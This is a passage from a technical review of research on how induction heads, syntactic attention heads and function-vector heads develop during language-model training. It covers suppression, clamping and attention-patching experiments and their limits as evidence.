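| Present to past tense | 293 | 55.3% | 78.2% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Singular to plural | 205 | 63.9% | 76.6% | 71.2% | 82.9% |

HAPAX did better in all six comparisons, and all the differences were significant except the one for past tense at 2.8 billion parameters. Target exclusion changed only one of these twelve scores, raising the smaller Vanilla model's accuracy on capitals by 1.1 points, or two countries. The smaller HAPAX model got 42.3% of capitals right, which required recognising the task and producing a name that was not in the prompt. Elimination cannot explain this accuracy, because ruling out five capitals leaves well over a hundred.

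Choosing three tasks after seeing the results could favour HAPAX, so it is safer to select tasks by a fixed rule. One such rule is to keep only the tasks where target exclusion left the scores of both 1-billion-parameter models unchanged. The eleven tasks that qualify are the past-tense and plural tasks, full-word capitalisation and all eight translation tasks. At 1 billion parameters, HAPAX averaged 23.9% on these tasks and Vanilla 21.1%. At 2.8 billion, HAPAX averaged 31.1% and Vanilla 26.2%.

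HAPAX's advantage on these tasks may still come partly from making fewer copying errors. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the labels in the prompt. Most of the errors made by three ordinary models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on three tasks including forming plurals, were copying errors.

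Ali and colleagues then used an artificial task, counting the vowels in a word, to find neurons that contributed to these errors. When they set the weights of these neurons to zero, the models' accuracy on other tasks generally improved. The models had not learned anything new about plurals or verbs, so removing a tendency to copy can raise few-shot accuracy by itself. A similar tendency may lower Vanilla's accuracy but not HAPAX's.

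Researchers could check this by preventing both models from giving any answer that appears in the examples and scoring only prompts that exclude the target. Vanilla would then also benefit from elimination. If it caught up with HAPAX on capitals and plurals, copying errors would explain the difference. If it scored well above HAPAX, HAPAX would have lost some ability that the current comparison does not reveal. On the film-review task, both models should score close to 100%, which would confirm that target exclusion makes the task uninformative.

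For now, the results on these tasks are good evidence that a model can learn to produce answers absent from the prompt despite weak inductive copying, but weaker evidence that suppression improves this ability.

### The stricter mask

Thresholded-HAPAX, which also masks pairs of similar tokens, scored about half as high as Vanilla on standard prompts. On the eleven tasks unaffected by target exclusion, it averaged 14.7%, compared with 21.1% for Vanilla. So the stricter mask reduced abstractive performance, and label copying in Vanilla does not explain the whole difference.

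Thresholded-HAPAX scored 23.4% on plurals, about 40 points below Vanilla, but it averaged 7.9% on translation, compared with 6.1% for HAPAX and 4.3% for Vanilla. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the similarity between tokens in different languages is usually below the threshold, so more of the training signal for translation remains.

The same reasoning may help explain the failures on plurals. A singular noun and its plural often have similar embeddings. If a prompt puts the same punctuation mark before each word and before its answer, as the published translation prompt does, the correct answer "dogs" would resemble "dog", which followed the same mark earlier, so the stricter loss would discourage it. But this cannot fully explain Thresholded-HAPAX's results, since antonyms can also have similar embeddings, and Thresholded-HAPAX scored 7.3% on the antonym task while Vanilla scored 0.7%.

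The translation results fit earlier evidence that copying exact tokens and copying meaning use different mechanisms. When Feucht and colleagues ablated heads that copy single tokens in trained models, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The HAPAX results extend this evidence to training, since translation developed even when exact copying had little reward. But accuracy was low in all three models, so these results concern only the early development of translation.

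### When abstractive accuracy begins to rise

If strong copying had to develop before abstractive learning, suppressing it should at least delay the capability. Şahin and colleagues looked for a delay in two additional pairs of models trained with other seeds. Under target exclusion, average abstractive accuracy stayed below 3% in both HAPAX and Vanilla until step 3,000, then rose together in both.

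In Vanilla, the copying transition was largely over by then. Its token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 around step 1,600 and then settled near 0.42. In HAPAX, the difference stayed near zero through step 1,800 and then became negative. Abstractive accuracy therefore began to rise at about the same time in both models, although only Vanilla had gone through the transition. This is stronger evidence that the sudden transition is not a prerequisite than equal final scores would be, because a model could reach the same final score after a long delay.

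Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy rise early in Pythia models, at around step 1,000. Vanilla used the same training settings, but its target-excluded abstractive accuracy was still below 3% at step 3,000. This supports the suspicion that the early rise came mostly from copying.

Target exclusion also weakens the onset comparison, because it can raise HAPAX's scores through elimination and lower Vanilla's through copying. This could hide a small delay in HAPAX. An average below 3% can also hide success on individual tasks, since one task at 100% and 33 at zero would average 2.9%. Plotting only the tasks whose answers rarely repeat would avoid the first problem, and plotting each task separately would address the second.

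### Why the token-loss difference mostly tracks copying

Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference to measure in-context learning in general. HAPAX's token-loss difference became negative even as its accuracy on abstractive tasks rose, so the two measures must capture different things.

One reason is that repeated pairs become more common as a text goes on. The 50th token has only 48 pairs before it, while the 500th has 498, so copying can predict more tokens at the later position. Vanilla predicts these tokens well, but HAPAX has learned to avoid predicting them.

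An invented example shows how this can reverse the sign. Suppose copying would correctly predict 5% of tokens at position 50 and 25% at position 500. On all other tokens, both models average a loss of 3.6 at position 50 and 3.4 at position 500, so extra context helps them equally. On the copyable tokens, Vanilla's loss is 2.0 and HAPAX's is 5.0.

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
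|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 3.52 | 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 3.05 | 0.47 |
| HAPAX | 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 5.0 = 3.67 | 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 5.0 = 3.80 | −0.13 |

The copyable tokens account for the whole difference between the models. If we exclude them, both have a token-loss difference of 0.2.

Şahin and colleagues similarly restricted the measure to the samples described earlier, where copying could predict neither token. Vanilla's sudden rise disappeared, and both models improved gradually. According to the project page, the two models' values were not statistically different. The jump that first suggested a link between induction heads and general in-context learning therefore came mainly from tokens that induction can predict.

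These samples give HAPAX some advantage, as they did in the comparison of losses. The advantage should be larger at the 500th token, where there are more earlier continuations to rule out, so HAPAX's token-loss difference could be slightly too high.

Average loss can also fail to show when copying develops. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Three models with different batch sizes all developed basic copying ability after about 38,000 updates, although they had trained on different numbers of tokens by then. Researchers should therefore test a capability directly to find out when it appears, rather than rely on the loss.

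### Function-vector heads still form

Şahin and colleagues searched for function-vector heads in HAPAX using Todd and colleagues' patching method, and found that these heads still developed. Ablating them reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same ranking in ordinary models. HAPAX therefore appears to perform abstractive tasks with a mechanism also found in ordinary models, which makes it less likely that it compensated by learning an entirely different one.

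However, the ranking is less informative in HAPAX than in an ordinary model. Many of HAPAX's strongest prefix-matching heads suppress the token they attend to, so removing them might not reduce accuracy even if prefix matching had helped the model learn earlier.

The function-vector heads in HAPAX are evidence against the idea that such heads can develop only from heads that copy well. They do not rule out a weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which a function-vector head starts with some prefix matching and later changes its role. Researchers could test this weaker version by tracing each of these heads back through HAPAX's saved checkpoints. If most of them never had more than a weak prefix-matching score, the weaker version would also become unlikely.

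Those checkpoints could also help explain a discrepancy in timing. Yin and Steinhardt first measured appreciable function-vector scores around step 16,000, but abstractive accuracy in the new Vanilla and HAPAX runs began to rise after step 3,000. Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints across training, so they may have missed function-vector heads that formed earlier. Alternatively, other components may support the first abstractive answers, and function-vector heads may take over later.

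## When suppression blocks the capability: syntactic attention in BERT

Two years before HAPAX, a similar experiment gave the opposite result. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suppressed a form of attention that tracks grammatical relations, and their models never developed the usual sensitivity to English grammar. They concluded that this attention was necessary for learning grammar. But they suppressed it by penalising attention directly, so the penalty may have caused some of the deficit.

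Chen and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT on books and English Wikipedia. BERT is a masked language model. It predicts tokens hidden at random positions (15% of positions in this experiment) rather than the next token, and it can use the words on both sides. They analysed the first 300,000 steps because training later became unstable.

### Syntactic Attention Structure and how to score it

Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "bird" and "nests" is "builds". During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads learn to specialise in particular links of this kind, a pattern called Syntactic Attention Structure (SAS). *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a blog post by study co-author Naomi Saphra, gives an example in which BERT must predict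 the hidden word "builds". A head specialising in subjects attends most to "bird", while one specialising in objects attends most to "nests".

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) measures how well these attention patterns match the grammatical links. For each head, Chen and colleagues take the word with the strongest attention to or from the current word as the head's guess at its parent. They then find the most accurate head for each type of relation. If $|R|$ is the number of word pairs with relation $R$, and $c_R$ is the number that the best head for $R$ gets right, then

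$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R c_R}{\sum_R |R|}$$

Suppose a text has 100 subject links and 300 adjective links. If the best subject head finds 60 and the best adjective head finds 240, the UAS is 300/400, or 75%. Chen and colleagues calculated UAS on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence, they hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens:

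$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with token $i$ hidden. BERT is correct on a pair if the grammatical sentence gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

### Grammar improves after the heads form

In ordinary training, BERT's loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS spiked at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

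Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding where a curve $f$ bent upwards most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

They call the break in UAS the structure onset and the break in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset. Both breaks remained abrupt when they replaced the scores with continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. The two onsets came in the same order in all three of their seeds. They also examined five models from MultiBERTs, a public collection of BERT models trained with different seeds. Both changes occurred before the 20,000-step checkpoint in those models, so they could not use them to confirm the order.

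SAS also appears abruptly when researchers vary the amount of data instead of the length of training. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. UAS rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the loss changed abruptly over the same range. This confirms that SAS and better prediction appear together, but having enough data could be a common cause of both.

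Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between SAS, measured by UAS, and either grammatical accuracy on BLiMP or loss across the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs seeds. The R² values they report, −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for loss, don't indicate the strength of any relationship, because an ordinary straight-line fit cannot have a negative R² on the points it was fitted to. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that the accuracy of probes did not explain BLiMP performance. Probes are small models trained to recover sentence structure from a language model's internal state.

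The missing correlation does not refute the prerequisite claim, because all 25 models may have had enough SAS. When Chen and colleagues promoted SAS during training, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had levelled off. They suggest that SAS may only need to reach a threshold. Comparing ordinary models cannot show what happens below that threshold, so they needed to suppress SAS.

### Penalising or rewarding syntactic attention

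Chen and colleagues added a term to BERT's usual loss, $L_{\text{MLM}}$:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

$D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, which a parsing program identified in the Wikipedia text. The score $\gamma$ adds the strongest attention in each direction between the two words, taking the maximum over all heads $h$ and layers $l$:

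$$\gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}+\max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}$$

A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention and suppresses SAS, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards it and promotes SAS. For example, if the strongest attention from "builds" to "nests" is 0.6 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value used for temporary suppression, this link adds 0.0007 to the loss. But the penalty is summed over all the links in a 512-token sequence, so 400 links with that score would add 0.28.

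Taking the maximum also prevents many weak heads from diluting the score of one strong head, which could happen with the average that Şahin and colleagues penalised. UAS stayed low in the suppressed models, but it measures the same attention that the penalty targets, so it can't rule out the kind of evasion seen in the HAPAX pilots, where heads copied from a neighbouring position.

The table shows the average over three seeds for each setting, with standard errors for BLiMP. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which researchers train the model further before testing it.

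| Training | Steps | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
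| SAS suppressed throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

With SAS suppressed throughout, neither UAS nor BLiMP showed a clear onset. BLiMP accuracy was 7 points below ordinary training at 100,000 steps and 13 points below at 300,000, so the models were not catching up. Each gap is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. The suppressed models still scored well above chance (50%), so they had learned some grammar.

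GLUE performance nearly recovered by 300,000 steps, but BLiMP accuracy did not, possibly because GLUE models receive further training without the penalty, which could let them use syntactic attention again. GLUE may also depend less on fine grammatical distinctions.

### An alternative strategy

The suppressed models' loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. For a short time, they predicted hidden words better than ordinary models did. Chen and colleagues infer that these models had learned an alternative strategy that normally competes with SAS.

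To find out what it was, they took fragments of different lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability of the correct token. In the suppressed models, predictions improved first for the longest fragments and then for progressively shorter ones. In ordinary models, predictions improved for all lengths at about the time SAS formed, although checkpoints were too far apart to separate changes that happened close together.

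The suppressed models also paid less attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models relied on the meanings of words across a longer context, more like a model that ignores word order. This is a plausible substitute for syntactic attention, since knowing that a passage is about birds helps to predict "nests", although it helps less in choosing between "build" and "builds". The evidence is indirect, and the study's text contradicts a figure caption on whether attention in the suppressed models was more or less concentrated.

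Here compensation was partial. The models found another way to improve their predictions, but it did not restore their grammar within 300,000 steps.

### Releasing the penalty

Chen and colleagues also suppressed SAS only early in training, then set $\lambda$ to zero. After 3,000 steps of suppression, SAS formed sooner than in ordinary training and the spike in UAS was larger. At 100,000 steps, these models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones (1.75 against 1.77). Chen and colleagues suggest that the early penalty helped the models learn other associations first, which made SAS easier to learn.

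They chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the release times they tried, so the advantage may partly reflect that choice. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The briefly suppressed models still assigned different probabilities from ordinary models, and this difference was larger than the difference between ordinary models with different seeds.

Longer suppression delayed and weakened the spike in UAS until it no longer occurred. Models did worst on every overall measure at 100,000 steps when the penalty was removed at around 6,000 steps, while they were learning the alternative strategy. The pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so having less time without the penalty was not the cause.

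These results resemble critical learning periods in animals, when a temporary lack of sensory input early in life can cause lasting harm to a skill. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in artificial networks, with the damage depending on when the disruption began and how long it lasted. They used Fisher information to measure how strongly a network's layers were effectively connected. This measure rose quickly early in training and then fell, leaving the network less able to reorganise.

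*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced the effect in simple networks where several pathways competed to process the input, so the cause does not have to be biological. Disrupting one pathway did the most harm early in training, and deeper networks were more affected. Such competition could explain the BERT results if the alternative strategy became established first and left little to gain from SAS.

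However, Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found a critical period. Their introduction says that the alternative strategy appears to end a critical period, but an appendix says that their results would not count as one, because models learned the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty was removed. The first description fits long suppression and the second fits brief suppression. They also say that the critical period does not persist in longer training, but their 300,000-step results for temporary suppression include only models released at step 3,000. Models suppressed for longer might still develop SAS eventually.

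A critical period could also cause errors in a test of necessity. If a capability fails to develop after the penalty ends, the model may have needed the circuit, or it may have become less able to learn anything new.

### Whether the penalty harms grammar directly

A transformer moves information between token positions only through attention. The penalty discourages strong attention between grammatically linked words in every layer, even in heads that don't specialise in that kind of link. It could therefore block information that any method of processing grammar would need. In the causal diagram, this is a direct effect of the training change on the capability.

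HAPAX has less of this problem because its loss does not restrict where heads attend. Inductive copying is also less closely related to abstractive tasks than syntactic attention is to grammar.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could have affected a related factor, but argue that the penalty is narrow enough that any such factor would be closely associated with SAS. That argument supports a broad claim about syntactic information, but showing that specialised heads must form would require evidence that separates the heads from the information they carry.

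The models with SAS promoted had worse loss and GLUE scores than the suppressed models, yet their BLiMP accuracy was normal. Poor language modelling in general therefore does not explain the suppressed models' grammatical errors. But promotion leaves the route between linked words open, so these results cannot show whether blocking that route caused the errors.

Syntactically linked words are often close together, so the syntactic penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. A closer control would penalise attention between unlinked words that are as far apart as the linked ones. If the control models also did badly on BLiMP, the loss of local attention could explain much of the result. Chen and colleagues do not report such a control.

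Individual BLiMP tasks could provide another test. In "These patients do respect themselves", the form of "themselves" depends on "patients", but the parent of both words is "respect". The penalty covers attention between a verb and its subject, which must often agree in number, but not attention between "patients" and "themselves". If the penalty harms grammatical performance by blocking information, it should lower accuracy more on subject-verb agreement than on reflexive pronouns.

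Chen and colleagues offer timing as further evidence for a link. When they moved the structure onset earlier or later, the capabilities onset still came after it. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not rule out a direct effect of the penalty, because removing the penalty lets SAS form and reopens the route at the same time. Both explanations also predict the recovery after brief suppression, when grammar returned to its usual level as SAS did.

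Models released late are more informative because their penalty ended but they still had no spike in SAS. If grammar depended on that spike, they should have done about as badly on BLiMP as models suppressed throughout, but Chen and colleagues describe the damage to the quality of late-released models as limited. This counts against the spike being necessary and suggests the continuing penalty caused part of the failure in models suppressed throughout. A gradual or weak form of SAS could still have been enough to learn grammar.

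The closest experiment to a replication somewhat supports the same suspicion. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next token from earlier ones. They trained one model without the penalty, one with $\lambda = 0.001$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$, each on 10 billion tokens. UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero with the weaker penalty, and hardly rose with the stronger one.

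BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger penalty, so suppression impaired grammar in a second type of model. But both penalised models ended with almost no SAS, so their final UAS does not explain the difference between them. The stronger penalty may have blocked more grammatical information. Alternatively, the brief appearance of SAS under the weaker penalty may have had a lasting benefit, which would be consistent with the prerequisite claim.

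In the unpenalised GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy also began to rise at about 4 million tokens, whereas UAS rose between 16 and 64 million. Accuracy levelled off near the end of that period and then rose again. Some grammatical ability therefore developed before SAS, though the later improvement may have depended on SAS.

Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting human reading times as training continues. Models with the syntactic penalty generally predicted reading times better by the end of training, despite their weaker grammar. A penalty on prefix matching kept the highest prefix-matching score near zero and reduced how much extra context helped. Aoyama and Wilcox did not test those models on abstractive tasks or report whether they could still copy.

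Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that a sustained penalty on attention between linked words impairs a model's grammar, but weaker evidence that specialised heads must form before the model can learn it. Introducing the penalty only after a model has learned grammar could help separate these claims. An immediate fall in accuracy would show that the penalty disrupts the use of grammar, apart from any effect on learning it.

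### Syntactic heads in finished models

Experiments on trained models show that grammatical information can travel by more than one route. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. The experiment used 48 sentences such as "The woman by the window is". The model could continue this sentence with "amused" if it treats "woman" as the subject, or "dusty" if it treats "window" as the subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

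The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means the model treats the true subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the other noun that way, so the model still favoured the true subject. Redirecting the four heads had a significantly larger effect than redirecting random heads, but only on one of two measures. GPT-2 therefore seems to have other ways to identify the subject, whereas the training penalty discouraged direct attention between linked words in every head.

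Another experiment found a clearer contribution from individual heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes three heads in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that help with filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and the missing object of "eat" in "What did she eat?" Amplifying the heads' output improved BLiMP accuracy on these constructions or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. The amplification also helped on a separate test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

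Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject-verb heads may have mattered more earlier in training and kept their attention patterns after other components took over. If so, a weak effect in the finished model would be compatible with the result in BERT. They could not test this because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public, but they propose repeating the experiment on Pythia, whose checkpoints are public.

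## Promoting or fixing the circuit instead of suppressing it

Researchers can also make a circuit easier to form, supply part of it ready-made, or reward it during training. For example, Wang and Murfet gave repeated tokens extra weight, and induction heads formed sooner, while Chen and colleagues rewarded syntactic attention in BERT.

Experiments that promote or fix a circuit can show that it is sufficient for a capability, meaning that once a model has the circuit, nothing else has to develop before it gains the capability. They can also show that having the circuit earlier speeds up learning, or that one part of a circuit is hard to learn until another part works. They cannot show by themselves that a model needs the circuit before it can learn the capability, because they never produce a model without the circuit.

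### Induction in a single layer

An ordinary one-layer model cannot form an induction head because the key at each position contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle in their smeared-key architecture by mixing each position's key with the preceding one:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that head $h$ learns during training. A value near 1 leaves the keys almost unchanged, so a head can learn not to use the mixture.

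In the sequence A B C A B, the mixed key at position 3 contains part of the key for B. A head at position 5, where the current token is B, can match that part and attend to position 3. Only the keys are mixed, so the head still retrieves information about C and can copy it. Mixing the keys therefore replaces the previous-token head that the model would otherwise have to learn.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, the sudden rise in the token-loss difference should now occur in one-layer models too, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, only part of the rise should shift from its usual time. In-context learning did develop in the one-layer model, and earlier than usual in models with two or more layers.

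The one-layer result is also evidence against one common-cause explanation, that the transition happens when a model learns to combine heads from different layers. A one-layer model can't do this, so the improvement does not require that general ability.

This is good evidence that a small model gains much of its in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference, once it can easily match on the previous token. It also suggests that ordinary models gain it later because they must first learn a two-layer circuit. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the new architecture had less effect.

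However, mixed keys may help with more than induction. For example, a head that looks for an earlier two-word phrase would normally depend on a previous layer to combine the two words, and some of the improvement could come from such heads. The token-loss difference also mostly tracks copying, so changing when it rises is weak evidence about when a model can learn abstractive tasks.

Any claim that induction requires a previous-token head must also be limited to ordinary transformers, since the smeared-key model can do without one.

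### Training a head without the rest of the model

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues went further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* by letting only the head change. They used a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Its input was a list of $N$ items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The model had to output that item's label.

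If each vector has length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that the model's training reduces to the 19 quantities described earlier, regardless of $D$ or $N$, under simplifying assumptions that include weights starting at zero. One of the three quantities that implement the head controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it. Another controls how strongly the final item attends to the label after its earlier copy, and the third controls how strongly the model outputs the label it retrieves.

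The head still formed without the other 16 quantities, and it formed slightly sooner. But the experiment cannot show that the task requires an induction head, because the restriction left the model no other way to solve it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran a less restrictive version of this test. Their transformers had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no multilayer perceptrons. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. They chose the labels at random for every sequence, so the network could not memorise an image's label and had to find it in the context.

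Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, when the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction, but removing even the strongest one from the trained network lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, because the other heads could perform the same function.

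To test whether the extra heads had mattered during learning, Singh and colleagues retrained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly on its own, but the sudden rise came later than in the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

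A single strong head was enough for the image task, and one strong prefix-matching head remained in HAPAX. The number of induction heads an intervention removes may therefore be a poor measure of whether it removed their function. However, the image task itself consists of matching and copying, so this result does not show that one such head could help a language model learn abstractive tasks.

### Why the circuit appears suddenly

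Singh and colleagues also used clamping to hold parts of the circuit fixed while the rest of the network learned. A clamp gives more exact control than a penalty, because training can trade a penalty off against the ordinary loss. They could try many clamps because an ordinary run took only about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

They divided the induction circuit into five steps. The first layer attends to the previous token and passes on its information, and the second layer does the reading, matching and copying.

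To explain why these steps might produce a sudden change, they used a small mathematical model in which success depends on the product of three vectors. The reason is easier to see with single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that should each reach 1. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

and gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate is only about 0.01, because improving $a$ hardly helps while $b$ and $c$ are small. If $c$ is already 1, the rate is about 0.1, and if $b$ and $c$ are both 1, it is 0.9.

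When all three numbers have to be learned together, the loss stays nearly flat at first, then drops quickly because each number becomes more useful as the others grow. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, $a$ grows at a rate of $1-a$, which produces a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. A smooth curve under clamping suggests that only one part was left to learn.

Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to the circuit around the strongest induction head.

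| Part held fixed | What the network still had to learn | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every step | Sudden drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Passing information on, matching and copying | Similar sudden drop |
| All the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
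| The first layer's work and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential curve |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential curve |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change: one in the first layer, one that does the matching in the second layer, and one that copies. Copying contributed to the delay in these networks, since the change was much shorter when the network did not have to learn to copy. Researchers had usually treated copying as the easy part.

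Fixing only the attention of the previous-token head made little difference, so supplying a circuit's attention pattern may not be enough to supply the circuit. Clamping all of the first layer's computation helped much more, but part of that advantage may be artificial, because the clamp kept information about the current and previous tokens separate, whereas a normal network has to disentangle the two.

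Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect induction attention, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying seemed to develop suddenly. But when they clamped attention to the same pattern from the start of training, the network learned to copy smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying had probably received little training signal until matching improved. A training curve can therefore rise suddenly because another component has improved, even if the ability itself is easy to learn gradually.

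The subcircuits also depend on different features of the data. Adding image classes slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the complete circuit. Two data changes that delay induction heads may therefore act on different parts of the circuit, and so have different effects on a capability that shares only one of those parts.

### The order in which the parts develop

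Information moves through an induction circuit from the previous-token head to the matching step and then to the output. Muşat and colleagues proved that a network learns these parts in the reverse order when only their three quantities are free to change. The output step passes a fixed threshold first, the matching step second, and attention to the preceding item last.

Even untrained attention provides some useful information. At the start, the model averages over everything in the context, and this average contains the correct label mixed with the others. Outputting the average is slightly better than outputting nothing, so the output step begins to develop. The untrained first layer also mixes a little of each item into the label after it, which gives the matching step some information to use. Once the model can match and output, training strongly favors sharpening the first layer's attention.

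The parts therefore help one another develop, but none has to be complete before the next can start developing. If untrained attention can provide enough previous-token information for matching to start, the weaker prefix matching left in HAPAX might also be enough to start whatever depends on it.

The proof also predicts that the time until the head forms grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs, so doubling a long list should roughly quadruple that time. Language models seem to behave differently, since in the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to them, doubling the context length reduces the number of training steps by about 35%. One likely reason is that a language model learns from every position in a longer text, whereas the minimal model makes one prediction per sequence. The parts may also develop in a different order in language models.

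Both studies give good evidence that some parts of a circuit depend on others, but mainly for how quickly they are learned. The unclamped networks all learned the complete circuit eventually. The task in each study was the circuit's own function, so neither tested whether a separate capability depends on the circuit.

### Supplying attention patterns from a trained model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested a capability that is more distinct from the circuit thought to support it. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had six facts, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model with wordings that did not appear in that person's training biographies, to check whether it had learned the facts and not just memorised sentences.

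The model first learned which answers were common overall. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues used attention patching during training to find out what caused the plateau. They saved checkpoints from an ordinary run, then started a second model from the same initial weights. Whenever the second model processed a biography, they replaced its attention patterns with those that one saved checkpoint produced on the same text. The model could still learn everything else, including what information its attention heads passed on and what its multilayer perceptrons stored.

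The second model generally learned faster when its attention patterns came from later in the first run. With patterns from after the first run's plateau, it had no plateau. This is strong evidence that the plateau occurs because the model has not yet learned where to attend.

Zucchet and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. To learn that a person was born in Shanghai, the model has to connect its error at the word "Shanghai" with the person's name. Unless it attends to the name, the correction spreads across irrelevant words. In the ordinary run, attention from the answer to the name did increase during the plateau.

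The earliest patterns, from steps 500 and 1,000, had the opposite effect. They were worse than an untrained model's because at that stage the model attended to the words that indicated the type of fact and neglected the name. What a model learns first can therefore hinder later learning if researchers hold it fixed, though in an ordinary run the model can move on from it.

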